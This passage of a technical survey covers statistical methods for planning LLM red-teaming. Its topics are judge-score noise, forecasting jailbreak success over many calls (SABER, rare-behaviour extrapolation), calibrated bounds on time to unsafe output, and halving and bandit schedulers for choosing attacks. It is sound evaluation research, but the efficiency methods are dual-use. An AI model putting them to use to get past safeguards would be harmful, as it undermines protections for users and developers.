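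Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured it in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps the rewrite that scores best on a small set of questions. For rewrites accepted in the first round, the apparent gain exceeded the gain on new questions by 9.1 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, 3.2 when it had 64 and 0.1 when it had 256. Early judge scores resemble the 16-question case because each is based on very few replies.

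The correction can change the ranking of efforts only if they belong to groups, such as attack families, with different averages or reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.5, a score of 7 in an attack family that averages 2 becomes 4.5, while a score of 6 in a family that averages 5 becomes 5.5. The evaluator should continue the second effort first, although its raw score is lower.

### Reducing the errors and what it costs

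The easiest remedy is to run the judge several times on each effort and average the scores. Averaging three independent scores would raise reliability from 0.5 to 0.75. An effort with an average of 7 would then have an expected true score of 6, compared with 5 for an effort with a single score of 7. For 100 efforts, this takes 200 more judge calls.

But repeated scores are rarely independent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ran 14 judges repeatedly on a set of chat answers and found agreement between 0.92 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found much less agreement on a benchmark of the same name. Its most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Sampling settings may explain part of the gap. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, the researchers' choice of randomness setting accounted for 38%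 to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. Each judge also had its own tendency to be strict or lenient, and repeating the scoring did not remove it. If three quarters of the error in the example came from such stable mistakes, three scores would raise reliability only to about 0.55.

Sampling new replies from the target gives more information than regrading the same reply, but each new reply requires another call to the target. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request before declaring a success. If 22% of flagged replies are truly harmful and the errors are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one of five flagged replies is harmful. The real chance is probably lower, because the judge may make the same mistake on several replies to one request.

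A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were often wrong about the same outputs. When all the others were wrong about an output, the remaining judge's accuracy could be as low as 17%. Averaging the judges' scores did not bring them clearly closer to the human ratings. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), two judges' behaviour scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.92, while a third judge's scores correlated with either of theirs at only 0.60 to 0.73. The third judge would add more new information, though the correlations don't show whether it is more accurate.

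A judge that works differently is more promising. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) replaces direct grading with a "semantic reconstruction game". On one set of human-labelled responses, this method scored 0.61 to 0.69 on F1, which combines precision and recall, compared with 0.07 to 0.58 for an ordinary judge. An evaluator could use one judge for the early signal and the other for the verdict. This adds at least one call per continued effort, and checking whether the two judges' errors differ requires some human labels.

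People can review the cases closest to the cut-off. In the example, continuing the top 30 of 100 efforts puts the cut-off at a score of about 4, with about 17 efforts within half a point of it. A judge can help to find close cases, as in *Probing agent overeagerness*, where it labels an action a "tough call" if it is near the limit of what the user allowed. But people are more reliable at deciding whether a reply is a failure than at grading its parts. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine reviewers labelled 40 responses, and their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two sub-judgments behind it. The reviewers should also check some of the highest scores, because a reply that the judge badly overrates will be far above the cut-off.

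A later checkpoint gives the judge more to read, but each extra turn requires up to 100 more target calls and 100 more judge calls. The scores may not become more reliable, because reliability also depends on how much the efforts differ. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge whose error rate stayed at 4.72%. A common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied. If most conversations settle into refusals by turn six, as in *ADVERSA*, the judge may be as accurate as before and still rank them poorly. Keeping each effort's scores from all earlier turns avoids this problem and requires no extra calls.

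## Predicting a long run from a short one

Judge scores help an evaluator rank unfinished efforts but don't show how many more failures a larger budget would find. To estimate that, the evaluator can run a short test, fit a curve to the success rate so far, and extend the curve to a larger number of calls, with a range for the uncertainty. Machine-learning researchers call this learning-curve extrapolation.

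Researchers first predicted long runs from short ones to reduce training. Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015) fitted a mixture of curve shapes to a neural network's accuracy early in training, and stopped if the network seemed very unlikely to beat the best one so far. (Hyperband, covered in the next section, stops weak runs without fitting a curve.) Researchers later built databases of complete curves, such as LCDB (2022), to see how real curves behave. Many improve steadily, but some get worse before they recover, and the curves of different methods can cross.

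An attack's success curve can't fall, because ASR@B counts every request that has succeeded within B calls, but the curve can flatten abruptly. The strongest attack that He and colleagues tested succeeded on 40.4% of requests after one call, 83.8% after five and 92.4% after ten, which left little to gain from the other 90 calls. Attack curves also cross, as in the reversals described earlier, so an evaluator has to predict how each curve will continue rather than compare current success rates.

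### The formula for repeated sampling

The prediction is easiest for repeated random sampling, where a request's chance of success, p, is the same on every call. The chance that N independent calls all fail is then (1 − p)^N. If each request has its own p, averaging over the requests gives

ASR@N = 1 − average of (1 − p)^N

Calculating this requires more than the average p. The table compares three sets of requests, all with an average p of 10%. In the first, every request has a p of 10%. In the other two, p follows a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. Its average is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many requests have a p close to zero.

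| Calls per request | p always 10% | Beta(0.5, 4.5) | Beta(0.2, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 45.3% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 79.8% | 57.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.999% | 93.5% | 73.0% |

After one call, the three sets look identical. After 100, nearly every request in the first set has succeeded, but a fifth of those in the second and over two fifths of those in the third have not. The hard requests cause the difference. In the second set, about 23% of requests have less than a 1% chance of succeeding on each call, and three quarters of those still haven't succeeded after 100 calls. The easy requests can't make up for them, because a request counts only once however often it succeeds.

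The Beta distribution also makes the average easy to calculate. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), so multiplying by (1 − p)^N just replaces β with β + N. The average is therefore a ratio of two constants:

average of (1 − p)^N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

B is the beta function, which makes the density integrate to 1. For large N, the ratio is close to the power law C × N^(−α), where C depends on α and β but not on N, and α sets how fast the ratio falls. Halving the number of unbroken requests takes 2^(1/α) times as many calls, which is four times as many if α is 0.5 and 32 times as many if α is 0.2.

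### SABER

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this formula into a forecasting method called SABER. The evaluator makes n calls for each request and counts the successes. SABER then finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The main version of the method uses only α, and starts from the success rate the evaluator has already measured:

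ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If 80% of requests have succeeded after 100 calls and α is 0.5, the forecast for 1,000 calls is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1^0.5, or 93.7%. (The paper remarks that a small α means success grows rapidly with more calls, but its own formula implies the opposite.)

SABER uses the pattern across all requests to infer how many of those that never succeeded in the short run have a small but nonzero p. The naive method estimates each request's p as its share of successful calls and puts these shares into the formula for ASR@N. It fails on requests that never succeeded in the short run, because it sets their p to zero and so predicts that they will never succeed.

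Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 harmful requests, using 100 calls per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. That takes 15,900 calls in place of 159,000. They ran three attacks (random changes to the text, a model trained to write suffixes, and a model trained to rewrite requests) against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with two judges, making 12 combinations. Over five runs of each, SABER's forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the naive method's by 12.04. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but its detailed results average 1.66.)

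The true success rate was above 97% in six of the 12 combinations. Both methods were more accurate in those six, with average errors of 0.8 points for SABER and 6.7 for the naive method. The table shows the other six, where the average errors were 2.5 points for SABER and 17.3 for the naive method.

| Attack | Target | Judge | True ASR@1000 | SABER | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained suffix writer | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
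| Trained suffix writer | GPT-4.1-mini | Language model | 72.2% | 70.0% | 58.9% |
| Random text changes | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Random text changes | GPT-4.1-mini | Language model | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Random text changes | Llama-3.1-8B | Language model | 88.0% | 88.9% | 65.4% |
| Trained rewriter | Llama-3.1-8B | Language model | 92.7% | 90.6% | 73.3% |

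The first and third rows also show why an evaluator should forecast before choosing between attacks. Under the HarmBench classifier, random text changes had a lower success rate than the suffix writer after one call, but overtook it by the fifteenth call and finished 17 points ahead.

SABER also works with less data. With 80 requests the average error was 2.1 points, and with 40 it was 2.9. For one combination, ten calls per request gave a predicted success rate of 93.1% after 50 calls, and the true rate was 93.3%. Inverting the formula gives the number of calls needed to reach a chosen success rate. Using 200 calls per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that three combinations would reach 95% after 466, 382 and 197 calls. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

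The method gives a confidence interval based on the uncertainty in α. If α in the earlier example is between 0.4 and 0.6, the success rate after 1,000 calls is between 92.0% and 95.0%. But this interval does not account for any uncertainty in the 80%. If the evaluator wants to generalise to other harmful requests, a sample of 159 leaves a margin of about six points either way on the 80%, and about two points on the forecast.

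The forecasts also reflect the judge's mistakes, because Feng and colleagues checked them against the same judge's labels. As the last section explained, false successes accumulate over repeated calls, so SABER could accurately predict an inflated success rate.

Triage can distort the fit, as it does survival curves. SABER allows a different number of calls for each request, and its errors grew only somewhat when Feng and colleagues varied the number at random. But if an evaluator stops the requests with low judge scores, the fit may include too little data on the hard ones and overestimate how often they will succeed.

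### Whether the power law holds

SABER's errors are small, but its forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in only two. Chance could explain this imbalance, since the combinations share requests and attacks, but so could an increase in α with the number of calls.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues for a model in which −ln p follows roughly a bell curve across requests. This makes extremely hard requests rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the share of unbroken requests falls faster and faster on a logarithmic scale. With Biroli's fitted values for one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about 37% of requests would remain unbroken after 100 calls, 7% after 1,000 and 0.4% after 10,000. A power law drawn through the first two figures would predict 1.4% for the third, more than three times the model's figure.

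Biroli tested the model on five open language models with three to nine billion parameters. It successfully extrapolated from 100 random variants of each request to 10,000 under two judges. But the fit used 300 replies to each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 replies per request, three times as many as the long run it predicted. The test therefore supports the shape of the curve but doesn't show that an evaluator could find it with fewer replies than the long run needs. Most of the experiments also added noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which outsiders can't do on a closed model.

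SABER's small errors suggest that the choice between the two models may not matter much for a forecast only ten times beyond the data. It matters more at 100 or 1,000 times.

Both models also assume that every request would eventually succeed, but some may never do so, for example because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues give a version of their formula in which a share π of requests is unbreakable, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. But π is very hard to estimate from a short run. A request with a p of 0.01% has a 99% chance of failing on all 100 calls, so it looks the same as an unbreakable one. In the Beta(0.5, 4.5) example, about a fifth of requests had not succeeded after 100 calls. If all of these were unbreakable, the success rate would stay at about 80% instead of rising to 93.5%.

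### Forecasting the worst of many queries

SABER predicts what happens when an attacker keeps trying the same requests. A developer about to release a model has a different problem, because users will send millions of different queries, and the most dangerous one may not resemble the average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used a small set of queries to estimate how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set would be.

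They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be far too small to produce a failure in testing and still be measurable. The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the small set.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b.
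4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to estimate the highest score among n queries, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high score is roughly linear in that score.

Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have a p of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 10^−4. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the one-in-100 query and the one-in-1,000 query. The line implies that it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%, although no query in the test was likely to fail even once in thousands of responses.

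Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested two Claude models and their base versions. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful response. This takes a single pass through the model but misses harmful responses worded differently, a limitation discussed earlier for loss. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

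The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

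The advantage was larger for predicting how many queries would exceed a given probability. Errors averaged about 0.8 orders of magnitude, against 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve. A third forecast concerned the chance of at least one failure when the model responds once to each of n queries:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A long run can have a high chance of producing at least one failure even if each query is very unlikely to cause one. For example, if each query has a 0.001% chance of failure, a run of 100,000 queries has a 63% chance of producing at least one. Forecasts of this chance based on 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

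They also tried a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 responses per query and checking whether they contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but some query in this test usually had a fairly high probability already, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%. Sampling at this rate takes at least 100,000 calls for 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing this number by dropping queries that are unlikely to end up among the top ten.

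One experiment tested whether the forecasts could help a red team choose which model to use for generating queries. The options were Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much. The team made 100 to 1,000 queries with each, then spent the rest of its budget on one of them. Across 223 settings, the forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, while always picking the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The forecasts are therefore useful, but the improvement is modest, and they lack uncertainty ranges that would show when a choice is little better than chance.

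### Bounds with a guarantee

A forecast from a fitted curve is unreliable if the curve is wrong. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, wanted a prediction that would hold even if the underlying prediction model was wrong. For each prompt, they predict a lower bound L on T, the number of responses a language model generates before the first unsafe one. T should be at least L for 90% of new prompts.

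The method starts with an ordinary prediction model, trained on prompts for which the researchers have already sampled many responses. The model estimates quantiles of T, such as the number of responses within which a prompt has a 10% chance of failing. These estimates may be poor, so the researchers check them on a separate set of calibration prompts. If more than 10% of those prompts fail sooner than predicted, the researchers use lower quantiles until the error rate is acceptable.

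Checking every prompt up to its bound may take too many calls, so the method tests a random selection. If a prompt with a one in four chance of selection is tested and fails too early, it counts as four errors. This weight of four makes up for similar prompts that weren't tested. Large weights make the estimate unstable, so the researchers choose the chances that keep the average weight as low as the call budget allows. Each prompt's chance is then proportional to 1/√c, up to a maximum of 1, where c is the number of calls its test would take. Below that maximum, a test that takes four times as many calls is half as likely to run.

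Davidov and colleagues applied this to 99,442 sentence openings that a small Llama model completed, with a classifier labelling toxic completions. The experiment used about 30 million responses. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget. The uncalibrated bounds were too cautious, and a simpler way of dividing the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

An evaluator could use such bounds for triage by stopping any effort whose lower bound exceeds the calls it has left. There are two obstacles. The first is the number of prompts. The formal guarantee allows coverage to fall short of 90% by up to

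√((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / m)

Here m is the number of calibration prompts, γ is the largest possible weight, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails altogether. If δ is 5% and every prompt gets tested, so that γ is 1, the shortfall is about 3 percentage points with 20,000 prompts but 36 points with 159. Real coverage may be much better, but an evaluator with a typical set of harmful requests can't count on it.

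The second, more fundamental obstacle is that the 90% is an average over all prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold for a group selected because its bounds are especially high or low, which is how triage selects efforts. Among 1,000 efforts with valid bounds, as many as 100 could find a failure earlier than predicted, and all 100 could be among those the evaluator stopped.

### Changing the budget during a run

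The guarantee also requires the evaluator to set each prompt's limit before seeing any responses, so the evaluator can't adjust limits based on what the target does, as in ordinary triage. DAPRO, which Feldman and Romano introduced in May 2026 in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?*, removes this restriction for multi-turn attacks. It reallocates the budget turn by turn while keeping a coverage guarantee.

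An evaluator can react to early results without biasing the estimate by deciding at random whether each effort continues and recording the probability used. Suppose an unpromising conversation has a one in four chance of continuing after turn 3, and a one in two chance after turn 6. On average, one in eight such conversations gets past both checkpoints, so one that does and then succeeds on turn 8 counts as eight successes, a weight of eight. The chance of continuing can be lower for weak efforts than for strong ones, but it can't be zero, because no weight can make up for efforts that had no chance to continue. Very low chances also make the estimate unreliable, since a single success with a weight of 100 can dominate it.

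*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) extends this line of work to tasks that arrive one at a time. Its method, PROBE, predicts an upper bound on the number of steps an AI agent needs to succeed, and aims to be right for 90% of tasks. After each task, it raises the next bounds if too many tasks have overrun and lowers them if too few have. When it skips a task, it substitutes the prediction model's estimate of the error for the missing result, and later corrects for this so that a poor model doesn't bias the bounds on average.

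On software repairs, document searches and instruction-following tasks, PROBE's coverage was close to 90%. Uncalibrated predictions fell below that, and a simpler calibrated method exceeded it but gave much looser bounds. The researchers suggest that PROBE could also be used to time unsafe behaviour, but their experiments timed only useful work.

In red-teaming, an upper bound on how long an effort takes to succeed would let the evaluator know when to give up on it. But a finite bound can be right for 90% of efforts only if at least 90% of them eventually succeed. On a well-defended model most never do, so the bound would have to be infinite for many of them. Lower bounds don't have this problem, since an effort that never succeeds satisfies any lower bound.

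### What breaks the forecasts

The repeated-sampling formula assumes that a request's p stays the same from call to call, which isn't true when an attack learns from the target's replies. In the agent benchmark by Jain and colleagues, 3 of 945 efforts succeeded in the first round. At a constant rate, at most 4.7% would be expected to succeed within 15 rounds, and fewer if the rate varied between efforts, but 11.4% did. The hazard, which is the chance of success in a given round for efforts that haven't yet succeeded, rose after the first round. Under repeated sampling it can only stay level or fall, so a rising hazard in a pilot is a sign that the formula doesn't apply. Biroli likewise excludes attacks that revise their prompts step by step.

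The bounds on time to an unsafe response are more robust in this respect because they allow each call to depend on earlier ones. But the calibration runs must use the same attack as the efforts they are used to predict.

Switching attacks can change the shape of the curve as well as its height. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that adding a prompt injection could turn slow, power-law growth in success into exponential growth. Biroli suspects that the exponential growth reported in such studies comes from the limited number of requests. If every request in a finite set can succeed, eventually only the hardest is left, and the chance that it still hasn't succeeded falls exponentially with further attempts. An evaluator who sees a curve speed up near the end of a run should therefore check how many requests have yet to succeed.

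A new defence can make a forecast obsolete. In the simplest case, a filter halves every p. For small p, this has nearly the same effect as halving the number of calls, so the success rate after 1,000 calls would be roughly what it used to be after 500, and the evaluator could rescale the old curve. Real filters rarely reduce every p equally. If a filter blocks some requests completely and leaves others alone, it limits how high the success rate can go, and the evaluator needs a new short run to find that limit. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts under changed conditions. Their small and large sets of queries came from the same source, and they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

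A short run is hardest to extrapolate from when it has no successes. SABER then has nothing to fit, and its best estimate is that the attack will never work, which is a stronger conclusion than the data support. If 100 calls on each of 159 requests all fail, the average p for those requests is probably below 0.019%, the highest value that would still produce such a result 5% of the time. With an average that low, the success rate could be anywhere from zero to 17% after 1,000 calls, and up to 85% after 10,000. An evaluator who can read the model's token probabilities may be able to narrow this range with the method of Jones and colleagues, which doesn't require any successful attacks. On a closed model that doesn't reveal those probabilities, the only way to narrow the range is to make more calls.

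## Dividing the budget: stopping weak efforts and continuing strong ones

The forecasts in the last section estimate what more calls would find. An evaluator with many unfinished efforts and a fixed budget also has to decide which efforts get those calls. The simplest rule is to give every effort an equal share. Most alternatives come from machine learning, where researchers choose between training settings, such as the learning rate, but don't have enough compute to fully train a model with each one.

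### Successive halving

Successive halving begins by spending equally on all efforts. The evaluator then ranks them by a signal, drops the worse half, spends the same total again on the rest, and repeats. With 64 efforts this takes six rounds, so a budget of 768 calls allows 128 calls per round:

| Round | Efforts running | New calls for each | Total calls for each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2 | 2 |
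| 2 | 32 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 | 32 | 62 |
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 126 |

The last two efforts get 126 calls each, instead of the 12 they would get under equal shares. If the signal is good, halving can therefore find failures that equal shares would never reach. Halving also needs few judge scores, because the evaluator grades each effort once per round instead of after every call.

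Halving can stop slow-starting efforts before they succeed. Suppose an effort would succeed on its tenth call but shows no sign of progress before then. It would succeed under equal shares, but under halving it reaches its tenth call only in the third round, after two cuts. If nothing distinguishes it from the other efforts, its chance of surviving both cuts is one in four. If other efforts show signs of progress, they rank above it and its chance is lower.

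The next table gives the best-case chance of success for efforts that show nothing until the call on which they succeed. The last column is for a schedule with only one cut, which gives all 64 efforts six calls and the better 32 another 12. It also uses 768 calls.

| Call of first success | Equal shares | Successive halving | One cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
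| 10 | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| 15 | 0% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 50 | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | 3% | 0% |

The best schedule depends on when successes come, which a pilot can show. In the agent benchmark described earlier, fewer than a third of the successes within 15 rounds had appeared by the third round. A first cut after two calls would be too early there, unless the target's first replies gave a useful signal.

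### What the guarantee requires

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, proved that halving returns the best option if the budget is large enough. They assume that each option has a value after each step, such as a model's error during training, that eventually settles at a final level. Two options are certain to be in the right order once each value's distance from its own final level is less than half the gap between the two final levels.

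Number the options from the best, 1, to the worst, n. Let t_i be the number of steps after which every option's value stays within half the gap between option i and option 1. Halving is certain to return option 1 if the budget exceeds

2 × log₂ n (rounded up) × the largest value of i × (1 + t_i), for i from 2 to n

A budget above n times the largest t_i is enough for equal shares. Suppose there are 64 options, and telling the best from its closest rival takes 60 steps and telling it from any other takes two. The formulas give 2,304 steps for halving and 3,840 for equal shares. Halving needs fewer because it can drop most of the bad options almost immediately.

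If all the options look the same until the tenth step, however, halving needs far more steps than equal shares. Equal shares needs 640 steps, while the guarantee for halving requires 8,448. The formula somewhat overestimates the number needed, but an exact calculation still gives 3,840, because all 64 options must get ten steps in the first round and each of the six rounds uses the same number of steps.

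In red-teaming, the value could be the best judge score so far. That score always settles, because it can only rise and the scale has a maximum. But if an effort gets nine flat refusals and succeeds on the tenth call, its score stays far from its final value until that call. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that when nobody knows how fast values settle, no amount of testing can rule out an option or confirm that it is the best.

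The proof also assumes that an effort's results don't depend on how the tester divides the budget. Attacks can still adapt to the target's replies, as long as each effort learns only from its own history. But if the provider adds a filter after seeing hostile calls, the efforts that run longest would face a stronger target, which violates the assumption.

### Hyperband

Successive halving also requires the evaluator to decide how many efforts to start. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) calls this the "n versus B/n" problem. With a budget B, the evaluator can start many efforts and cut most of them early, or start a few and run each one longer. The better choice depends on how soon the evaluator can tell strong efforts from weak ones, which the evaluator may not know in advance.

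Hyperband hedges by running several halving schedules of similar cost on different efforts. The table shows its schedules for a maximum of 64 calls per effort, keeping about a quarter of the efforts at each cut:

| Schedule | Efforts started | Calls before the first cut | Efforts kept after each cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 16, then 4, then 1 |
| 2 | 22 | 4 | 5, then 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
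| 4 | 4 | 64 | No cuts |

Together the schedules start 98 efforts and use at most 1,000 calls. An effort that would succeed on its tenth call is certain to reach that call in schedule 3 or 4, but in schedule 1 it must first survive two cuts.

If the early signal is uninformative, Hyperband is no better than plain halving for such efforts. It gives at least ten calls to 21 of the 98, which is about as many per call used as with plain halving. Hyperband helps when the signal is misleading, as with the harmful-intent score that usually ranked successes below failures. Plain halving would then drop the efforts that were going to succeed, whereas Hyperband runs 12 efforts for at least 16 calls regardless of their early signals.

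This protection is wasteful when the signal is good, because much of the budget goes to schedules that hardly use the signal. Li and colleagues advise spending most of the budget on one schedule if past experience favours it. For a red team, that experience could be a survival curve from a similar target.

### Tests of stopping rules on attacks

No published study appears to have compared successive halving with equal shares in red-teaming a language model. In the staged screen described in the first section, FAR.AI also spent more on attacks that did well in a small trial, but it used a fixed pass mark instead of a ranking. The closest evidence comes from older research on image classifiers, where an attack makes small changes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it.

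Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, used successive halving to choose among attacks. They tried 64 attack configurations on 100 images, kept the best quarter, doubled the number of images, and repeated until one configuration was left. This takes 11,200 tests of one attack on one image, while trying all 64 on the final 400 images would take 25,600. Attacks often tie when there are few images, so the researchers used the loss to rank tied attacks.

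On ten of 24 defended classifiers, their tool reduced accuracy by 3 to 51 percentage points more than a standard set of four attacks. On the others it was about as strong and typically twice as fast. But the tool also had many more attacks to choose from, so the comparison doesn't show how much halving contributed.

In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested a stopping rule more directly. Their attack restarts several times. At each restart, the rule ranks the images by a loss that measures how close the classifier is to a mistake, and drops those with the lowest loss. A low loss is a bad sign for the attacker here, unlike in the earlier section on loss. The rule drops no images at first, then a further tenth at each restart, and gradually gives each remaining image more computation.

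Liu and colleagues attacked images for up to 2,000 steps. The images on which the attack eventually succeeded ranked in roughly the top 60% by loss after 100 steps, and in the top 5% or better much later. Dropping half of the images after 100 steps would therefore have lost some successes, which was a good reason to begin cautiously.

The researchers added the rule to four attacks on each of four classifiers, with an average of 500 steps per image. It lowered the classifier's accuracy in all 16 comparisons, by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points on one classifier and by at most 0.4 points on the other three. The rule therefore helps, but not by much, at least for attacks that already have a large budget.

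For AI agents, *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It drops an option only when confidence bounds show that another is better, and it labels the result unresolved if the budget runs out first.

### Thompson sampling

Bandit methods update the allocation after every result, whereas halving makes a few large cuts. They are named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because the problem resembles a gambler's choice among machines with unknown odds. In red-teaming, each machine might be an attack method and each play an attempt on a new request.

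*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* used Thompson sampling for live feedback. This rule keeps a probability distribution for each attack's success rate. An untried attack starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), whose average is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). Before each attempt, the evaluator draws one random rate from every attack's distribution and runs the attack with the highest draw.

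Suppose attack A has succeeded in six of ten attempts, so its distribution is Beta(7, 5), with an average of 58%. Attack B is new. The table shows how B's first results affect its chance of getting the next attempt, if A's record stays the same.

| B's results so far | B's distribution | Chance that B goes next |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 42% |
| One success | Beta(2, 1) | 64% |
| One failure | Beta(1, 2) | 19% |
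| Two failures | Beta(1, 3) | 10% |
| Three failures | Beta(1, 4) | 5% |

Thompson sampling tries B because B's success rate is uncertain, but soon tries it much less often if it fails, which can be a mistake. Even if B's true success rate is one half, its first three attempts will all fail one time in eight, and B will then get only about one attempt in 20. B's chance of being tried never falls to zero, however, and in this respect Thompson sampling resembles DAPRO, the method described in the last section.

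Two other bandit rules are common. Epsilon-greedy usually runs the attack with the best record but picks one at random a fixed share of the time. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule runs the attack with the highest value of

success rate so far + c × √(ln n / n_i)

Here n is the number of attempts so far, n_i is the number made with attack i, and c is a constant the evaluator chooses. The second term is large for attacks with few attempts, so the rule keeps returning to them.

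### Bandits in red-teaming

Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, compared these rules while preparing for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest in which teams attacked coding assistants with a limited number of conversations. Each test began with 200 conversations divided equally among seven types of attack, and a planner then allocated another 200. The table shows the success rate in the second 200, with round-robin (using each type in turn) as the baseline.

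| Target | Round-robin | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 57% | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80% | 85% | 87.5% | 87% |

All three bandit rules roughly doubled the success rate on Claude. Most attacks already worked on the other two models, so there was little room for improvement, and the gains of 5 to 7.5 points could plausibly be due to chance.

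The planners differed more in which attacks they used. Against Llama, Thompson sampling used one type of attack in 121 of its 200 conversations and never used two others. One of those two had succeeded in 25 of 28 conversations (89%) under round-robin, while the type Thompson sampling used most succeeded 86% of the time. Leaving it out didn't lower the success rate, but the evaluator would have learned little more about a weakness that was probably just as serious. UCB used all seven types, between four and 57 times each. Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the contest because it performed well on every model and covered more kinds of attack.

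The team chose a different method for the second planner, which, for most attack types, separately picked among ten categories of malicious request, such as ransomware and phishing. UCB spread the conversations almost evenly because each category had too few for it to learn which ones worked. The team adopted epsilon-greedy, which had the highest success rate, at 87.5% compared with 84% for round-robin, though a gap of 3.5 points could easily be chance. Coverage shifted more, with 24% of epsilon-greedy's conversations going to computer worms and 2% to network attacks.

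A planner also depends on its judge, because each false success leads to more attempts. To detect malicious code, Horal and colleagues therefore preferred a judge with 88% precision and 75% recall to one with 75% precision and 94% recall.

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) compared UCB with epsilon-greedy for choosing among ten attack styles, such as slang or role-play. UCB had the lower success rate on five of six target models after one attempt per request, but it matched or beat epsilon-greedy on five of the six after ten attempts. This is consistent with exploration lowering the success rate at first and raising it later.

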